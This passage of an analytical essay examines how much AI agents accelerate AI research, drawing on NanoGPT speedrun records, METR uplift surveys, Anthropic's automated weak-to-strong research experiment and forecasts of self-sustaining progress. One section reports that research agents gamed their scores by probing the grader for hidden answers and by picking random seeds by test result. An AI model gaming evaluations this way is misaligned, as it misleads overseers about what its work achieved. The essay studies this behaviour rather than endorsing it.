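| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total, so on this evidence progress depended heavily on a few large steps.

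The extrapolation is very long, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the leading models of 2023 used over 100,000 times as many. An earlier estimate put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Even if that factor came entirely from small improvements, the two large changes would still account for over 70% of the gain.

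Scale also makes it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. If companies train the same modern design with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from using one old idea at a larger scale.

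### A large gain without a deep idea

The second change in the table corrected a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more text, but it gave too little to text. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took two years partly because the mistake did little harm until models became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive training runs.

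The correction required compute and careful measurement more than imagination. An agent with enough compute could plausibly have found it, so the share of progress that needs exceptional researchers is smaller than the share that comes from large gains.

The transformer is a better example for the sceptics. Researchers mostly from Google introduced it in 2017, but nearly all its parts already existed. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention to translation systems in 2014, which let a system look back at the most relevant words of the original as it produced each word of the translation. The shortcuts that carry information past each layer came from image recognition. Other researchers had already used attention among the words of a single text.

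The Google group dropped the recurrent part, which processes words in order, and built the network around attention. They ran several attention calculations side by side and added a signal for each word's position, since the order of processing no longer supplied it. An LSTM has to process the first 999 words of a text before the thousandth, while a transformer in training can process all thousand at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. But the transformer has to compare every word with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for a thousand words.

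Testing the transformer did not take a huge budget, since its advantage shows up even in tiny models. The rare part was the idea of removing something that everyone used, and AI agents are poor at removing things even from their own work. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents kept adding components to a training method and seldom tried removing any. A thorough round of removals improved Claude's best method further, and a laboratory could easily make such rounds routine. That would help agents discard parts they had added, but it might not lead them to question the basic design.

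### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach them all but picks slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is

*λ* × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

where *λ* is the share within the agents' reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are how fast each finds apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

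Suppose a training method has 100 possible improvements and agents can find 40 of them. Per million dollars, *r*ₕ is 0.1 and *r*ₐ is 1, so agents search ten times as fast. Starting from an untouched tree, each would find:

| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25 | 10 |
| $2 million | 35 | 18 |
| $5 million | 40 | 39 |
| $10 million | 40 | 63 |

The agents are far ahead at first, but they have almost nothing left to find by the time people catch up. A laboratory should therefore start with agents and switch to people once another dollar spent on agents would find no more than a dollar spent on people. That happens when spending on agents reaches

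(1 / *r*ₐ) × ln(*λ*(*r*ₐ − *r*ₕ) / ((1 − *λ*)*r*ₕ)) = ln 6

or about $1.8 million. By then the agents have found 33 improvements, and spending the same amount on them again would find fewer than 6 more. If the laboratory spends the rest of a $10 million budget on people, it ends up with 71 improvements, compared with 63 if it had used no agents.

The agents' discoveries put the laboratory ahead, but afterwards people find the same proportion of the remaining improvements per dollar as before. If the next AI model can reach 60 of the 100 improvements, up to 20 more come within the agents' range and progress jumps again. Each generation of agents therefore brings a one-time gain, whereas in most economic models better AI permanently raises the pace of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother, because new AI models arrive often and people also use AI in their own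 work.

The conclusion depends on how many improvements are within reach, which nobody has measured well. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents in March 2026 could do about a week of professional work, and in another about a month. They guess that initial training has relatively few easy improvements left, because learning whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. My example also counts all improvements equally. If the hard ones are worth more, as the transformer was, finding 40 of the 100 would bring much less than 40% of the total gain.

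### Thirty-one times faster in two years

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small transformer to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, making training 31 times as fast. METR sorted the records by how hard the idea behind each one was to find:

| Depth | What it takes | Example |
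|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Changing a setting or using an existing library | Installing a newer version of the training software |
| Moderate | Adapting a method with some expertise | Raising the amount of text per training step in three stages |
| Deep | A novel idea or an unexpected use of one from elsewhere | Giving each layer extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens |
| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopt | Muon, a new way of adjusting the model's connections |

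Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times as fast. If the gains multiply, deeper ideas contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. The shallow and moderate records would then account for 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, almost the reverse of what Gundlach and colleagues found.

The contest starts from a transformer, so no one can win by inventing it. It also fixes the approximate size of the model and the loss it must reach, and therefore misses gains that appear only in larger models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found no record with a clear gain of this kind. So the two results are compatible. After a large idea, small improvements can add up to a lot, but the contest cannot show how long they would continue without another large idea.

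A simple record may also depend on difficult work by someone else. One contestant made training about 30% faster with a simple switch to FlexAttention, a complex, newly released tool for programming attention. Methods from outside the contest made training 6.7 times as fast, and methods invented within it made training another 1.6 times as fast. Agents could have adopted many of the outside methods themselves, provided that someone kept developing new ones.

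AI agents contributed to four of the 77 records, all based on shallow or moderately deep ideas. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed. But many recent human records were no deeper, and the contest does not list failed attempts, so these four records are weak evidence on whether agents are worse than people at finding deep ideas.

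Prime Intellect tested this more directly in May, on a version of the contest where entrants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and can change little besides the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's connections. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments between them, and Claude got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. Both relied heavily on combining methods that people had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither could improve on the baseline. This fits the apple-picking model quite well, if we add that the agents could start improving again when people published new methods.

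### How much agents can do for the money

METR (2026) proposes measuring agents by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than agents. In the apple example, people working alone catch up with agents working alone at about $5.1 million, so that is the agents' expenditure horizon.

To estimate what people achieve, METR asked two leading NanoGPT contestants how long they had spent on six of their records. The records took about 140 hours and brought improvements of 9.8% in total. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates, based on the contest's code, and concluded that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure leaves out much of the time contestants spent thinking about the contest, and all the work behind the papers they drew on.

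METR then gave six models access to 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 each, and had them start from a record set in March. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Improvements of this size are equal to one or two typical human records. Since METR estimates that the whole contest took about $250,000 of human labour, the effect on overall progress was very small.

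The exact horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' changes were also less useful than the scores suggest. The person who runs the contest would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would do little for other models. He did like GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, a type of improvement people often contribute. On the other hand, METR's set-up probably wasted money, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of most costs, and the starting record already contained some work by agents. The test also measured only agents working alone, and people working with agents may do better than either alone.

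Newer models get further in the optimiser contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 18 models on this contest, where the human record had by then fallen from a starting point of 3,290 steps to 2,600. After 24 hours, Opus 4.8 had closed 16% of that gap and Claude Fable 5 had closed 41%. Fable 5 eventually closed 82%, though it ran for almost nine days and Opus 4.8 for three. If each new model improves this much, the pauses between jumps could be short.

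Public results showed little sign of this by August. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including NanoGPT, a chess program and methods for compressing text, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. AI had contributed to five NanoGPT records by then, but these made up a fairly small part of the total gain. Reports of security flaws in software, by contrast, had risen sharply.

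These data end before OpenAI's October results on multiplication and the Fourier transform, and they exclude unpublished company work. Anthropic has also deliberately limited how much its public models help with frontier AI development. The August results are therefore good evidence that agents had not yet transformed public work on algorithms, but weak evidence about what companies achieve internally with their best models.

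### Does more compute grow more apples?

The apple-picking model assumes that the number of possible improvements is fixed. In Anthropic's view, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which would mean that new improvements keep becoming possible. If every increase in compute creates new improvements that are easy to find, agents may never run out of them.

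Some old ideas start to work at larger scales. Training on human feedback is one example, and Epoch AI gives another, training models to reason at length. This would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A laboratory with a long list of failed ideas could have agents retry them on each new generation of models.

Larger systems also create new problems to fix. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. When the company buys more chips, the extra communication between them lowers this to 40%, so doubling the number of chips would provide only a third more computing power. Engineers who restore the 60% make training 1.5 times as fast, but they only recover the efficiency lost by expanding. Agents can do useful work of this kind indefinitely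 without making the methods more efficient than they were before the expansion.

Retesting old ideas is also hard because a change that helps small models may not help large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a change could make small models worse and large ones better. Agents that keep only what helps small models would discard such a change. Choosing which failed changes to retest on large models requires research taste.

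The reply is therefore strongest while compute keeps growing quickly, because the transformer's advantage keeps increasing, neglected ideas become useful and engineers always have something to fix. If growth slows, all three sources of progress weaken and new ideas matter more. Better training text may be an exception. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its essay with little growth in training compute, and it thinks data is the more likely explanation.

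By a rough calculation, progress might slow by about a third without breakthroughs. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result about fourfold a year, which compounds to about 1,000-fold over five years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is too high, partly because it may count repairs like the one above as new efficiency. If the guess is right and includes one tenfold breakthrough every five years, the five-year gain without that breakthrough would be about 100-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. That is two thirds of the former pace, and agents could make up the difference by finding smaller improvements 1.5 times as fast. This would be harder if the supply of small improvements depends on the large ones, as it does in the NanoGPT contest, where every record is a refinement of the transformer.

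## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

Agents can make up for missing breakthroughs only if they speed up the rest of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much their researchers use agents. Most of these figures measure activity, such as the amount of code or the number of experiments and running agents, and estimating a rate of progress from them takes several doubtful steps.

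### What the laboratories counted

OpenAI measured how heavily its research staff used coding agents. The median researcher used them modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. Researchers who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since counting began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

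OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so the figures don't show how much agents help the people who choose the experiments.

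Anthropic published its own measurements eleven days later. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on Epoch AI's automation scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August, meaning that share was rated level 4, one step below full autonomy, up from less than 1% in February. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the growth took about five months. Around 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

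The overall speed-up can't be calculated from the 26% alone, because Claude also collaborated on roughly another 65% of the work and Anthropic did not report how much faster that went. If Claude had taken over 26% of everyone's working time and left the rest as it was, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35.

### Why these figures can mislead

Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code as they used to. That could overstate the speedup, because agents may write longer programs than people would, and researchers ask them for tools that nobody would otherwise have built. Counting code also leaves out help that produces no code. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them and now uses the time for other improvements.

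Task speed has a similar problem. Suppose an agent builds a chart-plotting tool in one hour that would have taken a researcher ten. The task went ten times as fast, but if the tool is worth only an hour of her time, she has gained nothing. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027.

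METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express reported that in informal Slack polls and interviews, staff using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The first users of a new model are probably also the most enthusiastic about it. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, had already found that a staff survey there provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

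Staff can also underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. A researcher who compares her day with and without an agent may overlook how her colleagues' agents help her, for example by making training software crash less often.

### When developers felt faster but were slower

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which METR compared how much developers believed AI sped up their work with its measured effect. METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. The developers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

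The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, their 12-fold gain is really 8-fold, though nobody has measured whether people still misjudge by that much.

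Quentin Anthony, one of the 16 developers, thought developers kept turning to AI because it might solve the whole problem at once, and trying that was more fun than solving it themselves. He also mentioned getting distracted by social media.

The slowdown result is now mostly out of date, because current agents are far better than the assistants of early 2025. But METR (2026) had trouble repeating the experiment, because more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI.

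If developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, the trial underestimates AI's benefit. Suppose AI makes no difference to half of a developer's tasks and cuts the time for the other half by three quarters. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves her 37.5% of her time. But if she keeps the second half out of the trial, the trial will find no benefit. METR's new estimate is therefore probably a lower bound, and trials like this get harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

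### Nine agents on one research problem

One way around these difficulties is to give agents a whole research problem and score what they produce. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic did this with an AI safety problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always being able to tell which answers are right. Researchers study a smaller version of this problem by training a strong model using only a weaker model's flawed labels.

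Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. They scored each training method by

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 to 79.4%.

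Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own workspace. Each agent could propose an idea, test it using little compute, train the models and send its predictions to a server that returned a score. It could also post findings to a shared forum and download the other agents' code. The agents had no set procedure to follow. In earlier versions, they had to go through fixed steps from proposal to full training, and they did worse because they committed to ideas before checking the assumptions behind them.

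Many of the agents' methods were simple. One scored 0.68 by training the student model first on the half of the examples the teacher model was most confident about, and then more gently on all of them. Another scored 0.75 by keeping only examples whose labels were consistent with which texts the student model represented as similar. Wen and colleagues thought people would not have come up with this second method. They also say that many research directions they had expected to fail worked for the agents.

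The agents' best method reached 0.97 after five days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. If they worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the NanoGPT contestants, their labour cost about $17,000, roughly as much as the agents' computing.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people. They tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones, and two researchers with a few months might have done much better. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could keep adjusting a method until it did well on the test itself.

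### Different starting points

Wen and colleagues ran the experiment with and without research directions. Agents that were each given a different, deliberately vague direction improved faster and reached a higher final score than agents given none.

Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families, and calculated the entropy of the mix:

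entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. It is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one. Entropy fell quickly without directions, but assigning them prevented the collapse.

More detailed instructions led to much worse results in preliminary tests. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas beforehand, but the ideas again clustered around self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice. Vague directions kept the agents exploring different ideas while leaving them free to drop whatever didn't work.

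Wen and colleagues suggest that research may need diversity more than taste, if taste means only picking directions that turn out well. This is plausible for their problem, where each training run took less than two hours, but much less plausible where each direction would occupy a large cluster for a month.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and adjusted only the settings. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming because it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

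Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. They think this was partly because they tried only the simplest way of asking the model which reply it preferred. They add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

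Agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In programming, they ran the code to see if it worked. Some worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on.

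So agents can already do useful research on a checkable task at a reasonable price, but people chose the problem, built the test, supplied the directions and caught the cheating. The one result tried in a full-scale system did not help.

### Has frontier progress sped up?

Surveys and experiments like these cover only parts of the research process. If AI is speeding up the whole process, models should be improving faster, and that should be visible in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

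Epoch AI found an acceleration, but it started too early for agents to be the cause. The best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. By METR's measure, the length of tasks AI can complete began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore almost double the pace of progress with little help from AI systems doing research.

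The evidence for a second acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic, whose own version of the index includes unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, allowing for other evidence, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. He had expected something like this, but METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

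Such estimates depend on where the new trend starts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two estimates that Anthropic made in the spring. If the new trend starts with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second factor is so much larger because one exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview, dominates the shorter trend. The three internal models Anthropic trained between July and October make the newer estimate more robust, but it still covers only a year.

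Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. According to Globaia, adding other laboratories' models lowers the estimate. This could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, perhaps because it was catching up in some areas. Frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because each improvement shows up sooner as a new record. In one of its tests for acceleration, Epoch AI avoids this by drawing a straight line between successive records instead of holding the score flat until the next one.

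The index also covers only the abilities that benchmarks test. METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and the top two models on Epoch's public index still fell short of its standard for employees.

Revenue is a rough check that doesn't use benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But this acceleration may only reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

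### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

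The 80% figure is the least certain part of the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The public evidence fits METR's account, but it would also fit a new training method that kept producing gains for a year, as training models to reason did after 2024. METR saw internal data that could help distinguish these two explanations, so its judgement deserves some weight.

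METR's reviewers also thought Anthropic had been too cautious in public. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In his reply to METR, reported by Boston 25 News, McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

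Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for the overall pace to double. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods contributed two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

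Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. If they matter equally,

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster-working laboratories also use up easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the present figure is about 10, between Redwood Research's 5 and Anthropic's 40.

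She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. The agreement is encouraging but is weak evidence, because her calculation could easily have given 5 or 20, and the staff's figure may be inflated. Dividing that figure by 1.5, the factor from METR's trial, would give 8, which is also compatible with a doubling.

### Who gains most?

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that the main gains come from giving people results sooner. This may explain how a tenfold uplift is compatible with agents that write poor papers and choose timid projects. If an agent writes the code, starts the experiment, watches for faults and reports back, a researcher who used to test one idea a week might test five, though she still supplies the ideas. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them.

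If so, the best researchers should gain the most in absolute terms. Suppose two in ten of a strong researcher's experiments lead to something useful, compared with one in ten of an average researcher's. If agents let both run thirty experiments a month instead of ten, the strong researcher goes from two useful results a month to six, and the average researcher goes from one to three. The strong researcher is still twice as productive, but her lead has grown from one useful result a month to three.

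Agents could also narrow the gap by helping to design experiments. The best model already does this more efficiently than hired experts on small problems with a clear score. An average researcher who follows its advice might find something useful in two experiments out of ten, matching the strong researcher, who would gain only speed. Average researchers probably gain more than strong ones on projects where feedback is quick, and less where it is slow.

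There is little evidence to test this. MIT has disowned a widely cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that the most able materials scientists gained the most from AI, so the paper should be disregarded.

The available figures show that gains are uneven. wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quotes a developer's report in which heavy users of AI estimated their uplift at a median of 2 and an average of over 3. The average is so much higher because a few people reported very large gains. For example, five users with gains of 1.5, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 would have a median of 2 and an average of 3.2. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile uses nearly 12 times as much AI as the median researcher.

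Neither company has published whether its heaviest users are its best researchers, and some people could be heavy users because their work suits agents, such as maintaining infrastructure. A laboratory could test whether stronger researchers benefit more by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month before the rest, then comparing the gains of researchers with strong and average records.

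## Could better AI judgement make progress feed on itself?

AI may have doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Each improvement in methods makes the next AI system a better researcher, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Whether AI's own work keeps raising the pace depends on whether AI's research ability improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

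Suppose a laboratory has doubled the efficiency of its methods, and doubling it again will take twice as much research. If the improved AI lets the laboratory do 2.5 times as much research each month, the second doubling takes 20% less time than the first. If the laboratory can do only 1.5 times as much, the second doubling takes a third longer, and later ones take longer still.

Anthropic's recent record can't show which of these is happening, because the company's staff and compute were growing too. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if both stopped growing.

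### When one improvement pays for the next

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If 1% more fertiliser makes a harvest 0.5% larger, the elasticity is 0.5.

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *C* the capability of AI models, and *R* research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. Four elasticities matter:

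| Elasticity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *a* | How much faster improvements arrive with 1% more research effort |
| *b* | How much the growth rate falls when methods are already 1% better |
| *v* | How much capability rises with 1% better methods |
| *u* | How much research effort rises with 1% more capability |

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to

*R*^*a* / *A*^*b*

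Without help from AI, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

With AI, methods that are 1% better make models *v*% more capable, which adds *u* × *v*% to research effort. *R* therefore grows in proportion to *A*^(*uv*), and the growth rate becomes proportional to

*A*^(*auv* − *b*)

This rises as methods improve only if *auv* is greater than *b*, or in other words if

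(*a*/*b*) × *u* × *v* > 1

The ratio *a*/*b* is the return to research. If it is 1, keeping research effort 1% higher eventually makes methods about 1% better than they would otherwise have been.

### Where the 15% comes from

The return to research can be estimated from history. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the effect of rising effort must cancel the effect of harder ideas, so the return, *a*/*b*, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1 because they use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, and staff and chips at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year.

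For *v*, they use the relationship between training compute and the ECI, treating each extra ECI point as the same proportional gain in capability. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

If the return is 1, each doubling of efficiency must at least double research effort for progress to feed on itself. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%, or slightly more once the gains compound. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would need to have made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

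Nobody has measured the real gain per point, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point, which is well below the threshold.

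Even 9% is probably too high, because staff may overestimate their uplift and experiments still need chips. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls to about 4%. The two numbers also come from different models, since the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The threshold is just as uncertain. By another estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year. If effort still triples each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But effort may now be growing much more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth did not speed up to match, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

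An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If uplift went from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last eight, the gain per point would have more than doubled, from 5% to 13%. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been increasing.

The later staff survey doesn't settle this. Self-reported productivity at Anthropic doubled, to about 12-fold, within a few months. At the company's recent pace of roughly 29 points a year, productivity rose 7% per point if the doubling took four months and 15% if it took two.

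### Spurts, and money

A laboratory that meets the condition today may not meet it next year. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, the total compute needed can then fall by at most half. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. This could easily happen if AI is good at improvements that are quick to check, such as faster code, but poor at designing new kinds of model.

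The condition also leaves out money. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues derive a longer condition that includes these economic loops. AI progress could therefore keep accelerating even if the research loop is too weak to sustain it alone. The acceleration would be slower, because building data centres takes longer than changing software.

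### A model built around taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the same race but gives research taste a much larger role. In the first of the model's three stages, AI takes over coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the end of this stage as the point where a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for this was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

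In the second stage, AI's taste catches up with the best human researcher's. The project calls a system at this level a superhuman AI researcher, because it makes all human researchers obsolete. AI takes over from the weakest researchers first, so a laboratory's average taste initially rises slowly. Once AI is better than nearly everyone, the average rises as fast as AI's own taste.

In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. One milestone on the way is artificial superintelligence, which at virtually all cognitive tasks would have twice the lead over the best humans that the best humans have over the median professional.

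The model treats coding and taste very differently:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Faster coding raises experiment throughput, but with diminishing returns, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Better research taste multiplies the progress made at any given throughput. The project therefore expects better taste to be the main driver of any explosion in AI progress.

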